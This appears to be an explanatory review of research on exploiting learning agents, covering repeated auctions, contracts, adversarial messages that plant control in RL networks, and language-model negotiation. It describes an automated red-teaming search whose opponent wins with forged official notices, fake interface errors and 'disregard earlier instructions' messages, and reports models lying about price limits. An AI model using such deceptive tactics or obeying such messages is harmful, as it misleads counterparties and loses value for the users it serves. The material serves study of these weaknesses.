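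Deng and colleagues prove that, against any no-regret learner, an optimiser can earn at least about its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing to a fixed strategy. It can do this by repeating its Stackelberg strategy until the learner settles on the best reply. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimiser can earn no more than that value on average, because each option the learner chooses must be close to the best reply to the optimiser's average play in the rounds where the learner chose it.

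In the auction, the buyer could always avoid losses by bidding nothing, but in these general games the optimiser's moves change what the learner earns, and the learner may have no safe option. The theorem therefore covers opponents who can do real harm as well as those whose only leverage is information. Under the theorem, the optimiser cannot gain by manipulating the learning process, but the Stackelberg outcome may itself be bad for the learner.

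### What protection costs

A standard method for getting low swap regret, due to Blum and Mansour, runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each option. Each copy handles the rounds in which the learner chooses its option. With ten options, 10,000 rounds and payoffs of up to $1, the best guarantee Hartline gives for this method limits swap regret to about 10 cents a round, compared with 3 cents for ordinary regret.

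Even low swap regret may not protect a learner much at first. Hartline shows that the optimiser's extra gain is at most the learner's swap regret multiplied by a constant, but the constant depends on the game and can be enormous. Learners must also meet stronger conditions in games where a player has private information that changes from round to round, such as the value of today's item. This is why the auction buyer was vulnerable with only two bids, although Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with two options cannot be manipulated in a game without private information.

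*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simpler method for auctions. The bidder learns one rule for all values instead of keeping a separate record for each, and the rule never assigns a lower bid to a more valuable item. The rule specifies what share of the bidder's values goes with each bid. For example, the bidder might bid nothing for the lowest half of values and 50 cents for the rest. After every round, the method calculates how small changes in those shares would have affected the bidder's expected earnings. Any no-regret algorithm can then use these figures to adjust the rule.

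When the strategy is expressed this way, any revenue beyond what an honest auction would earn appears as regret. An honest auction is one where bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Since a no-regret algorithm keeps its regret low, the seller can't earn noticeably more per round than from the best honest auction, even with several bidders and a different auction format every round. This result requires that all the bidders use the method, that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning, and that a bid of zero never costs anything. Even exponential weights is then safe, although a seller can take everything from a buyer that uses it in the ordinary way. The weakness therefore came from how the buyer set up the learning problem, not from the formula for updating the weights.

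Ordinary regret is more informative in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, low regret is enough to prevent an opponent from steadily earning more than the value of the game, which is what each side can secure by playing well. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that the optimiser's extra earnings can't exceed the learner's regret, but an optimiser that knows the payoffs and the learner's rule can collect an amount of the same order.

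How an optimiser exploits a learner depends on how fast the learner adapts. If the learner is slow, the optimiser can play the same strategy every round and gain while the learner finds out which options are bad. If the learner is fast, the optimiser can keep switching strategies so that the learner is always responding to an outdated one. Over *T* rounds against a learner with step size *η*, the first approach gains an amount proportional to 1/*η*, provided the learner has some bad options to try, and the second gains an amount proportional to *ηT* in nearly all randomly generated games. The learner does best with a step size of about 1/√*T*, which still leaves the optimiser an extra total of about √*T*. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, that is 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 units per round, and 1,000 units over a million rounds, or 0.001 units per round.

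### When a manipulable learner does well

A learner that nobody can manipulate isn't always better off. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who pays a worker a bonus for each success but can't see how hard the worker tries. Suppose each success is worth $60 to the employer, and the worker has three options:

- doing nothing, which never succeeds;
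- moderate effort, which costs the worker $10 and succeeds half the time;
- full effort, which costs the worker $30 and always succeeds.

The best constant bonus is either $20, just enough for moderate effort, or $40, just enough for full effort. Either way the employer makes $20 a round.

The employer can instead offer a mean-based worker a bonus of slightly more than $40 for the first half and nothing after that. In the first half, the worker makes full effort and gains about $10 a round, while the employer makes $20. When the bonus stops, the record of full effort worsens by $30 a round and that of moderate effort by only $10. The worker switches to moderate effort and continues unpaid until the gains from the first half are gone. The employer now makes $30 a round, for an overall average of $25, and the worker ends up with almost nothing.

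Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract, and prove that a contract of this form is the employer's best strategy whenever each project either succeeds or fails. They also find a range of cases in which both sides do better than under the best constant contract, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. Both can gain because the employer, expecting unpaid work later, may find it worthwhile to offer a much higher bonus at the start, and the worker doesn't always lose all of that gain later.

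There may be no single best learning algorithm. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms for a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against at least one. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, while exponential weights is not in some games. But infinitely many other algorithms are Pareto-optimal too, and some give up protection against one kind of opponent to do better with another. Someone who expects to face a seller with a schedule of free items should prefer low swap regret, whereas a worker with a generous employer might reasonably choose differently.

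The free-fall contract also requires the employer to know roughly when the relationship will end, and the auction scheme has the same weakness. In the auction, the seller gives away 600 items before earning anything, and its total earnings don't exceed those from a constant price of 25 cents until after round 800, so the scheme fails if the buyer leaves earlier. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the possible end dates are spread widely enough, no changing contract can guarantee the employer even a small percentage more than the best constant contract at every one of those dates. A learner could therefore protect itself somewhat by keeping its departure date uncertain, even without a better algorithm.

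### Several learners at once

An online marketplace may deal with thousands of sellers, each with its own pricing program. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the marketplace can sometimes manipulate these programs even if every one of them has low swap regret.

In their counterexample, two learners and an optimiser each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns $1 if it matches the optimiser, and the optimiser earns $1 if the learners differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability of choosing 1, but they randomise independently. Their choices differ most often when that probability is 50%, and then they differ half the time.

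The optimiser can keep them there by playing 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, since neither number ever builds up a lead. A fixed strategy does worse, even if the optimiser tosses a fair coin each time. Chance streaks in the tosses give one number a better record, so both learners lean towards it and agree more often.

The proved advantage over the best fixed strategy is only about 12 extra disagreements per million rounds, although the true figure could be larger. The learners also lose nothing, because they match the optimiser about half the time, as they would against a fair coin. So the example refutes a general guarantee but doesn't show that marketplaces could make much money this way. It also shows a limit of these algorithms, which keep totals and ignore the order of events. A learner that noticed the alternating pattern could match the optimiser every time.

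Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that are safe when all the learners use them. But in every round these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing alone. Computer scientists know of no fast way to do this for games in general and doubt that one exists. Collina and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable, because fast algorithms that protected groups of no-regret learners in every game would also give a fast way to find approximate equilibria. Learners that shared secret random numbers could act as one learner and avoid the problem, but competing sellers may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Zhao's method avoids the problem only because it is limited to auctions for one item, in which the optimiser is known to want revenue.

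### Messages that interfere with learning

The sellers and employers above change what the learner earns, though it could refuse to deal with them. The adversary had less power in an early experiment with neural networks. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained small networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. At each step, the adversary could only add a message to what the network observed. The message had no effect on the rewards or on what happened next, and it didn't hide any of the network's other observations.

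The adversary also had to send the same message whenever the situation was the same, and it couldn't see the network's actions or internal settings. An evolutionary search trained the adversary on other networks. After each batch of complete training runs, the search adjusted how the adversary chose messages and kept the changes that worked best. For one task, this meant training more than 8 million networks from scratch, which took two hours on four graphics processors.

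The researchers used four simple simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher) and playing a simplified version of the video game Breakout. During training, networks that received the adversary's messages did far worse than those that received random messages or only zeros. When an adversary aimed to help instead, its messages made the networks learn faster.

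The harmful messages seem to have worked by making the network's lessons from different parts of a task conflict with each other. In Cartpole, learning from the early steps of an attempt undid what the network had learned from the later ones. Another adversary, which could adjust its messages while the network was learning, did less damage in the end because the network learned to ignore it. That adversary reacted to the network's current behaviour and didn't plan for how training would change that behaviour.

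Lu and colleagues also tested whether messages sent during training could give the adversary control later. In Reacher, the network learned to move the arm to a blue circle while the adversary's messages built up hidden associations. After training, the adversary used new messages to steer the arm to a yellow circle. It had only one attempt at each trained network and had never practised on that network. Even so, in Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher it did almost as well as a program that controlled the machine directly. The training messages had made different networks respond to later messages in nearly the same way, so the adversary could predict how an unfamiliar network would respond.

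By Good's theorem, free information can't hurt an agent that is able to ignore it. These networks could have ignored the messages without losing anything, but they first had to learn to do so, and the adversary disrupted that learning. Lu and colleagues prove that the attack can't affect a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of situation and message, if it starts out treating all messages alike. Updating one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same parameters to respond to every situation, so learning about one situation can worsen its response to another.

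Their first recommended defence is to remove any input that outsiders could control and the task doesn't require. Their examples include tags on the content that trains a recommendation system and billboards in view of a self-driving car's cameras. These inputs are hard to find automatically because each message depends on the current situation and so seems to contain useful information about the task.

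## How much can an optimised opponent take from a language model that is free to walk away?

The adversary that disrupted small networks during training needed millions of them to practise on. An adversary facing a language model can instead practise by starting new conversations. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an opponent that bargains with a model repeatedly and keeps whatever approach earns the most.

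Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers often work from a list of known attacks, or have a second model judge whether a conversation went wrong. Wang and colleagues instead scored attacks only by the opponent's profit. Hard bargaining and forged notices are therefore both scored by the profit they bring, and the search can find tactics that nobody thought to list.

### Four games with a safe way out

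In each game, two players share a maximum of ten turns. On its turn, a player can send a message, make a formal move such as an offer, or both. Each player knows the rules and its own private values, but not the other player's. The instructions tell the players to maximise their own payoffs and remind them that they don't need to reveal private information.

- **Ultimatum bargaining:** The players divide 100 points. Each has a reservation value of 30, so its surplus is its share minus 30, or zero if they don't agree.
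- **Bilateral trade:** The opponent wants to rent a graphics processor for 24 hours. The rental is worth $80 to the opponent and costs the target $40 to provide.
- **Provision-point game:** A joint project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Both commit money without seeing the other's amount. If the total falls short of 100, they get their money back.
- **First-price auction:** An item is worth 30 to each player. Each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

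The target can guarantee itself at least zero in all four games by rejecting every split and every price, committing nothing to the project, and bidding no more than 30 in the auction. If it ends up below zero, its own response caused the loss, so these games measure information-only leverage.

### A search that sees only profit

The target model and its instructions stayed the same throughout. The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the search changed only the opponent's prompt. Wang and colleagues adapted a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which its inventors designed to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. Their version works as follows:

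1. Write three variants of each prompt in the current pool.
2. Play several games with each variant against the target, and average the opponent's surplus.
3. Keep the four variants that earned the most and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until there have been five rounds, then return the best prompt.

With these settings, the search tests only about 60 prompts per target. It doesn't reveal why a prompt worked or require a theory of how the target makes decisions.

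Wang and colleagues then played 20 new games with the winning prompt and 20 with the plain prompt that the search started from. The new games matter because the best of 60 prompts probably got some of its score by luck, which won't carry over.

### Taking more than there was to gain

In ultimatum bargaining, the two reservation values add up to 60, so any accepted split of the 100 points leaves a combined surplus of 40. If the opponent's surplus is more than 40, the target's must be negative. For example, if the target accepts a 95–5 split, the opponent's surplus is 65 and the target's is −25, whereas refusing would have left the target with zero.

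| Target | Opponent's average surplus, plain prompt | Opponent's average surplus, optimised prompt | Target's average surplus against the optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

With the plain prompt, the opponent got about half of the 40 points from every target. With the optimised prompt, it left all six targets worse off on average than if they had refused every offer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 in all 20 games, although the reservation value in its instructions was 30.

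Wang and colleagues don't report how many deals each target accepted, but the number can be worked out from the average surpluses if the opponent's and the target's averages come from the same 20 games. Each deal adds exactly 40 to the players' combined surplus, and a game without a deal adds nothing. For the first five targets, the two averages add up to 40, so these models accepted a deal every time. For GPT-5.2, they add up to 26, so 13 games ended in a deal and 7 did not.

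Over the 13 deals, the opponent's surplus averages about 60 and the target's about −20. GPT-5.2 therefore settled for about 10 points on average when it needed 30 to break even. The published 95% interval for this case, 25.28 to 52.92, fits this inference, because 13 results of 60 and 7 of zero would give an interval of almost exactly that width.

The opponent's average of 39.1 makes GPT-5.2 look safer than it was. GPT-5.2 avoided a deal in about a third of its games, but it lost more on each deal it accepted than Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5 lost on their average deal. With only 20 games, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

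Wang and colleagues label their published intervals as the *increase* in the opponent's surplus, but the intervals appear to be for the surplus itself. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase is 44.5, but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. In the auction, one interval reaches 30.72, although the opponent can't earn more than 30.

The mislabelling doesn't put the main finding in doubt. The opponent's surplus rose for all six targets in all four games. The least certain of these 24 increases has a one-sided p-value of 0.023, meaning that chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 2% of the time.

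### The other three games

The table below gives the opponent's average surplus with the plain prompt, followed by its average with the optimised one.

| Target | Trade | Joint project | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 | 6.8 → 24.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 | 9.2 → 27.6 |
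| Kimi-K2 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 | 4.5 → 27.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 | 7.6 → 16.8 |

In the trade, a surplus above 40 again means that the target lost money, because the opponent paid less than the $40 it cost the target to provide the rental. Five of the six targets lost money on average. GPT-OSS-120B rented out the processor for about $20.

GPT-5.2 did better in this game. Its results varied so little that it must have made a deal in all 20 games, at an average price of about $43. On average it kept only about $3 of a possible $40, which was still slightly better than refusing. By the test for information-only leverage, it bargained badly but wasn't clearly exploited, although a few of the deals may have been below cost.

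The joint project works in a similar way. If the opponent's surplus is above 40, it has paid less than 30, so the target has paid more than 70 for something worth 70 to it. In every game with GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent committed nothing, and the target paid at least the whole 100 and lost at least 30. With MiniMax-M2.5, the opponent's surplus was 39, just below the threshold, which corresponds to the opponent paying 31 and the target paying at least 69. An average below 40 can still include games in which the target took a loss, as GPT-5.2's ultimatum result does, because games in which the players never funded the project count as zero.

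In the auction, a losing bidder pays nothing, so a target that loses has a surplus of zero and has only missed a chance to gain. But the opponent's results are hard to explain unless its messages persuaded the targets to bid very little. If it won every auction against GPT-OSS-120B, it paid less than 1 on average for an item worth 30 to both players. The target could have outbid it and kept nearly all the gain.

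### What the messages claimed

Wang and colleagues grouped the optimised opponent's messages by similar wording and had a language model name the groups, of which there were 21 across the four games. Several were ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split or making small concessions in turn. The deceptive ones included:

- **Invented rules.** The opponent posed as an official, an auditor or the software running the test. It announced a default settlement or an approved price range, or warned of penalties for haggling.
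- **False technical notices.** It claimed that an error had swapped the players' shares on the screen, so that a terrible offer was really a generous one, or that the auction used different units and only tiny bids were valid.
- **False limits and deadlines.** It claimed to have a small fixed budget, or a cheaper offer elsewhere that was about to expire.
- **False cooperation.** In the auction, it suggested that both players bid about 15, then bid 20 itself.

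It also asked targets directly for the lowest price they would take, while raising its own offer a little at a time.

Unlike the sender of the termite letter, who told the truth and relied on how the homeowner reasoned, this opponent mostly relied on the target believing false claims. A target that thought the screen had swapped the shares would be right to accept 5 points, because it would expect to receive 95. Its mistake was to trust the other player about rules that its own instructions had already explained. Many of the false notices referred to a test or a benchmark, and the target really was in one, so this kind of message might be less convincing to an agent running a shop.

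Wang and colleagues say that the opponent repeatedly used urgency, official-sounding procedures and plausible limits. It did not rely mainly on prompt injection, which is text from an outside party that a language model treats as an instruction to follow. A filter that looks only for injected commands would therefore miss many of these tactics.

The two are hard to separate, however. At least six of the 21 sample messages, one from each group, tell the target to disregard earlier instructions or its usual strategy, and others give orders in the name of a false authority. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each type of message earned. The sample message about swapped shares proposes the 95–5 split that GPT-OSS-120B accepted every time, but they don't say which message went to which target. A few injected commands may have brought in a large part of the profit.

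### How far the results reach

The games are very simple. Each ends within ten turns and its outcome depends on one or two numbers. The target can't check a claim with anyone else or remember an opponent who cheated it before. An agent with access to a marketplace's official rules, or a person to ask, might have rejected many of the false notices. Wang and colleagues also left out games in which a player's output wasn't a valid move.

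In other respects, the experiment may understate what an adversary could take. The search was small, and it used one model as the opponent throughout. A real adversary could try thousands of prompts, or use a stronger model to write them.

The target also could not adapt. Wang and colleagues had the targets draw up short rules from the most damaging games, and those rules made most of the same attacks fail. An operator who noticed the losses could do something similar, and the adversary would then have to search again.

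### Tests on later models

The targets are no longer current. OpenAI, for example, has replaced GPT-5.2 with several newer models. No published test seems to have repeated the profit-driven search on any of them. The nearest comparisons use opponents that bargain, or even deceive, but haven't adapted to a particular target.

Ordinary bargaining rarely leads recent models into a loss. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, negotiated prices with scripted counterparts. Each model played 1,800 games, and in 600 of them no price could suit both sides, so any deal would have cost the model money. Twelve models never made a deal in those games, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. Some counterparts bargained hard and applied pressure, but none adjusted its approach to the model it faced.

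The wording of messages still had a small effect. In some versions of the game, the counterpart's messages gave genuine hints about its attitude, and in others they were bland. The wording never changed which offers the counterpart would make or accept, yet all 13 models ended up with a smaller share of the available gain when they received the hints. The loss ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points, and for nine of the models it was too large to attribute to chance. A model that ignored the hints would have avoided this loss, so this is a mild case of extra information making an agent worse off.

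Deceptive messages not tuned to a target do more damage, though much less than the optimised ones. For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft gave a language model some 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked for about 12 ideas from each, which produced about 30,000 bargaining tactics. The articles ranged from game theory and marketing to climate science and ancient trade routes. In a tactic drawn from an article on neural networks, the buyer claimed that his payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3. The buyers used these tactics on a seller with ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller.

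When two copies of GPT-5.1 bargained without the tactics, neither made a losing deal in 1,000 games. With the tactics, GPT-5.1 sold for less than $4 a bean in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. GPT-5.2, by the inference above, accepted a losing deal in about 13 games out of 20. Selecting the tactics that work probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it, because the games also differ. If an adversary tried each of the 30,000 tactics once and 0.5% worked, it would have about 150 to try again, and could keep those that worked repeatedly.

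Huang and colleagues also found that models coped well with familiar tactics, including appeals to authority, but failed on ones that people would find absurd. The two teams may have found much the same weakness and described it differently, although this result seems to conflict with the success of false official notices in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues class made-up treaties and invented technical limits as absurd, and these are close to the false rules and notices that the profit search found.

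Newer models can also give away nearly all the gain from a deal even when the other side uses no tricks. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought a product for a user who had set a maximum price. They almost always closed a deal, but usually so near the maximum that the seller got nearly all the gain. When GPT-5.4 was instructed to push for the best outcome, its share of the available value rose by 12 percentage points.

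When Microsoft gave the sellers manipulative tactics, the buyers refused to deal more often, and those that did deal scored about as low as before. This doesn't show that the buyers resisted manipulation, because the score doesn't distinguish a poor bargain from a real loss: a deal at the user's maximum price scores zero, and so does any deal above it. The score had more room to fall in a second task, where agents scheduled meetings for a user. Manipulative requests there led GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to accept noticeably worse times.

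*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from tests of ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody optimised the opponents, but they still made false claims. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that had cost it 22.4. It told the buyer, GPT-5.1, that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had already worked out in its private notes that 25 would bring a profit. GPT-5.1 relied on the claim in its own notes, and the two never reached a deal.

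Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept losing deals when it bargained with another copy of itself. This happened in 8 of 90 games where each side knew only its own value, and in 5 of 90 where both also knew that a profitable price existed. It never happened when they knew each other's exact values. In 11 of these 13 cases, the model had written in its notes that it should reject the offer. For example, one buyer valued the item at 41.4, calculated that paying 55 would lose it 13.6, wrote that it should reject the offer and then accepted it.

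These mistakes show that a model can work out that a deal is bad and still agree to it. They are not evidence of manipulation, and Erdogan and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort, which may have made the mistakes more common. But a profit-driven search would keep any message that made such mistakes more likely, whether or not the message fooled the model. In this experiment, a software check blocked all 13 deals before they took effect.

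## Does knowing how the other side thinks win a better deal?

The profit-driven search found damaging messages without any account of what its targets wanted. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave language models knowledge of the other side, such as its priorities or its lowest acceptable price, but this often failed to get them a better deal.

### A car sale with the other side's priorities in hand

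In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model and warranty. In each trial, random weights set how much each term mattered to each side. An agent's score ran from 0 for the worst contract it could sign to 1 for its ideal contract.

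In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The prompt also explained how to profit from the list by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed and offering terms just good enough for it to accept. Each arrangement had 100 trials.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
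| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two and could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. Knowing the buyer's priorities clearly didn't help the sellers, but the evidence that it hurt them is weaker.

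The standard errors are too small to include failures scored as zero, so these scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failures count as zero, the Qwen buyer averages about 0.57 when neither side has a list and 0.56 when only the seller has one, so its gain disappears. The seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31.

The agents noticed what the other side wanted. A language model read their written reasoning and checked whether each preference they mentioned was among the other side's five strongest and whether they had its direction right. Agents with a list passed about 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Their prompts contained the answers, which makes this less impressive, but agents without a list also did better than chance. Before anyone had made an offer, one buyer with a list noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and planned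 to push on terms the seller cared little about.

The agents got nothing in return for their concessions. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities. With Qwen, when only one side had a list, that side got the least back for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who got their way.

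Cosentino and colleagues then made each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied by offering free accessories in exchange for a $5,000 trade-in. Each proposal made sense alone, but they moved the trade-in value in opposite directions. Among Qwen agents with lists, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the contracts more efficient.

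The prompts may explain some of the soft bargaining. Both agents were told from the start that reaching a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. The reservation value was the score of the worst permitted contract, so nearly every permitted contract counted as better than no deal. No permitted deal could leave an agent worse off than refusing, so the experiment can show bad bargaining but not exploitation.

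### The first number on the table

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an early number to pull later judgements towards it.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately used anchors in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* In one example, the seller's target price for an apartment was $2,550 and the GPT-4o buyer's was $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,400 when the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o buyers paid more after a high opening, yet were more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted anchoring better and got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

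Knowing how the other side thinks can improve a deal only slightly. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) simulated a camera sale in which raising the seller's opening price from $520 to $550 raised the average price that Gemini 1.5 Pro paid from about $432 to $445. When Gemini 1.5 Pro named the first price itself, it paid about $423. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it went first.

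These models are old, but the car sale suggests that larger and newer ones share the weakness. An opening offer costs nothing to make, and the target could ignore it. To exploit the weakness, a seller needs to know that the target's counteroffers follow the first number, but that knowledge doesn't reveal what the target values.

### How ignorance got the better price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave agents the other side's exact reservation value, which ought to be more useful than a list of priorities. The agents negotiated over ten cheap items such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. For rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they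 traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

The negotiations used four arrangements: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew the range that limit came from. Each of five models played both roles against itself, with 80 negotiations per arrangement. The table shows the buyer's average share of the available gain.

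| Model | Both knew | Only the seller knew | Only the buyer knew | Neither knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Standard bargaining theory implies that if only one party knows the other's limit, that party can take most of the gain. Here, the party with this exclusive knowledge always got the smaller share.

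The offers explain much of this. When one side didn't know the other's limit, about two-thirds of its opening offers would have meant a loss for the other side, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew. Its typical opening offer was a fifth of the way into the range from the end that favoured it. For rice, that means a buyer opening at about $1.38 to a seller whose limit might be $1.65. The uninformed side then made large concessions but still finished ahead. Compared with when both sides knew the limits, the informed side opened a little more gently, conceded more, and made final offers that were worse for itself by 13% of the available gain for sellers and 21% for buyers.

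Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment to bargain hard. They suggest that the informed side settled for a deal because it knew one was possible. The informed side had no good reason to be swayed by an impossible opening offer, because its prompt gave the range from which the other side was guessing.

Ignorance may have been unusually safe in this set-up because the ranges guaranteed that a profitable price existed. The models also played only against themselves, and the smaller Qwen3-8B didn't show the effect. The advantage came partly from the wording of messages, but more from the prices offered. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange only prices, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, while the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

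### How often they lied, and who believed them

The side that knew more also tried to mislead the other. GPT-5.2 rated the transcripts on a scale from 0 (outright lies about one's limit) to 4 (helpfulness even against one's own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading claims that stop just short of lying.

For the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, the informed side lied outright in 4–7% of these negotiations according to the GPT-5.2 judge and in 10–25% according to the GLM 5.2 judge. One researcher scored 20 transcripts by hand and was stricter than every model judge, so the lower range is probably too low.

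A second scale measured credulity, from 0 for ignoring or questioning everything to 4 for complete trust, with 2 as neutral. GPT-5.2 gave the uninformed side averages of 2.3 to 2.7, while GLM 5.2 scored some of the buyers just below 2. These scores describe general trust, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't report what share of lies the other side believed.

An individual lie could still get an agent a better price. In one sale of a loaf of bread, neither side knew the other's limit. The seller, Claude Opus 4.7, could have gone as low as $1.32 but said it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that. On average, though, agents that knew the other side's limit misled their opponents and still got the worse price.

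### Training a small model for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent with its share of the available gain, or nothing if there was no deal. They trained a buyer or a seller in separate runs against an untrained copy, using two training algorithms. In the main comparison, the trained agent and its untrained predecessor both knew the other side's limit, so they differed only in training.

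Training buyers moved prices in their favour by about 45% of the available gain. Training sellers moved prices in theirs by 35% with one algorithm and 47% with the other. The trained agents also became less honest, though deception was not part of the reward. On the five-point scale, honesty fell by about 0.35 for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for sellers, depending on the algorithm.

With the second algorithm, the trained seller's average price in completed deals was slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer made an average loss equal to about 3% of the available gain, whereas it had kept 63% of the gain against an untrained seller. The buyer's prompt told it that it could always buy elsewhere at its limit, so it would have lost nothing by refusing. The seller exploited the buyer through offers and messages alone, but its aggression reduced the share of negotiations that ended in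 a deal by 28 percentage points.

It is hard to tell from the messages why this worked. A version trained to play both roles told a buyer of salt that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. It asked for $7.00, and they settled on $6.50, which was above the buyer's limit of $6.17. But even such bland messages mattered. Without messages, a trained buyer lost nearly all its price advantage in one test, and a trained seller's rate of completed deals fell from 63% to 2.5% in another.

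The trained model was small, didn't reason in writing before answering, and faced an opponent that was just as weak. The shift in prices and the loss of honesty also appeared with goods worth up to $10,000, but nobody has shown that the same treatment would work on a large model.

### When exact knowledge pays

Erdogan and colleagues found some situations in which knowing the other side's values did help. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item, and some versions allowed only one offer and one answer. When the seller made that offer, telling only the seller both sides' exact values raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with games where both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge left sellers no better off, or worse off, for nine of the ten models. This makes sense because a seller making the only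 offer can ask for just under the buyer's limit, while a seller that can only accept or reject an offer has little use for knowing that limit.

In auctions with sealed bids and asking prices, exact values also gave the side that had them a larger share, for all four models tested this way. The opposite result in the grocery sales may therefore depend on having several rounds, which give an extreme opening offer time to work.

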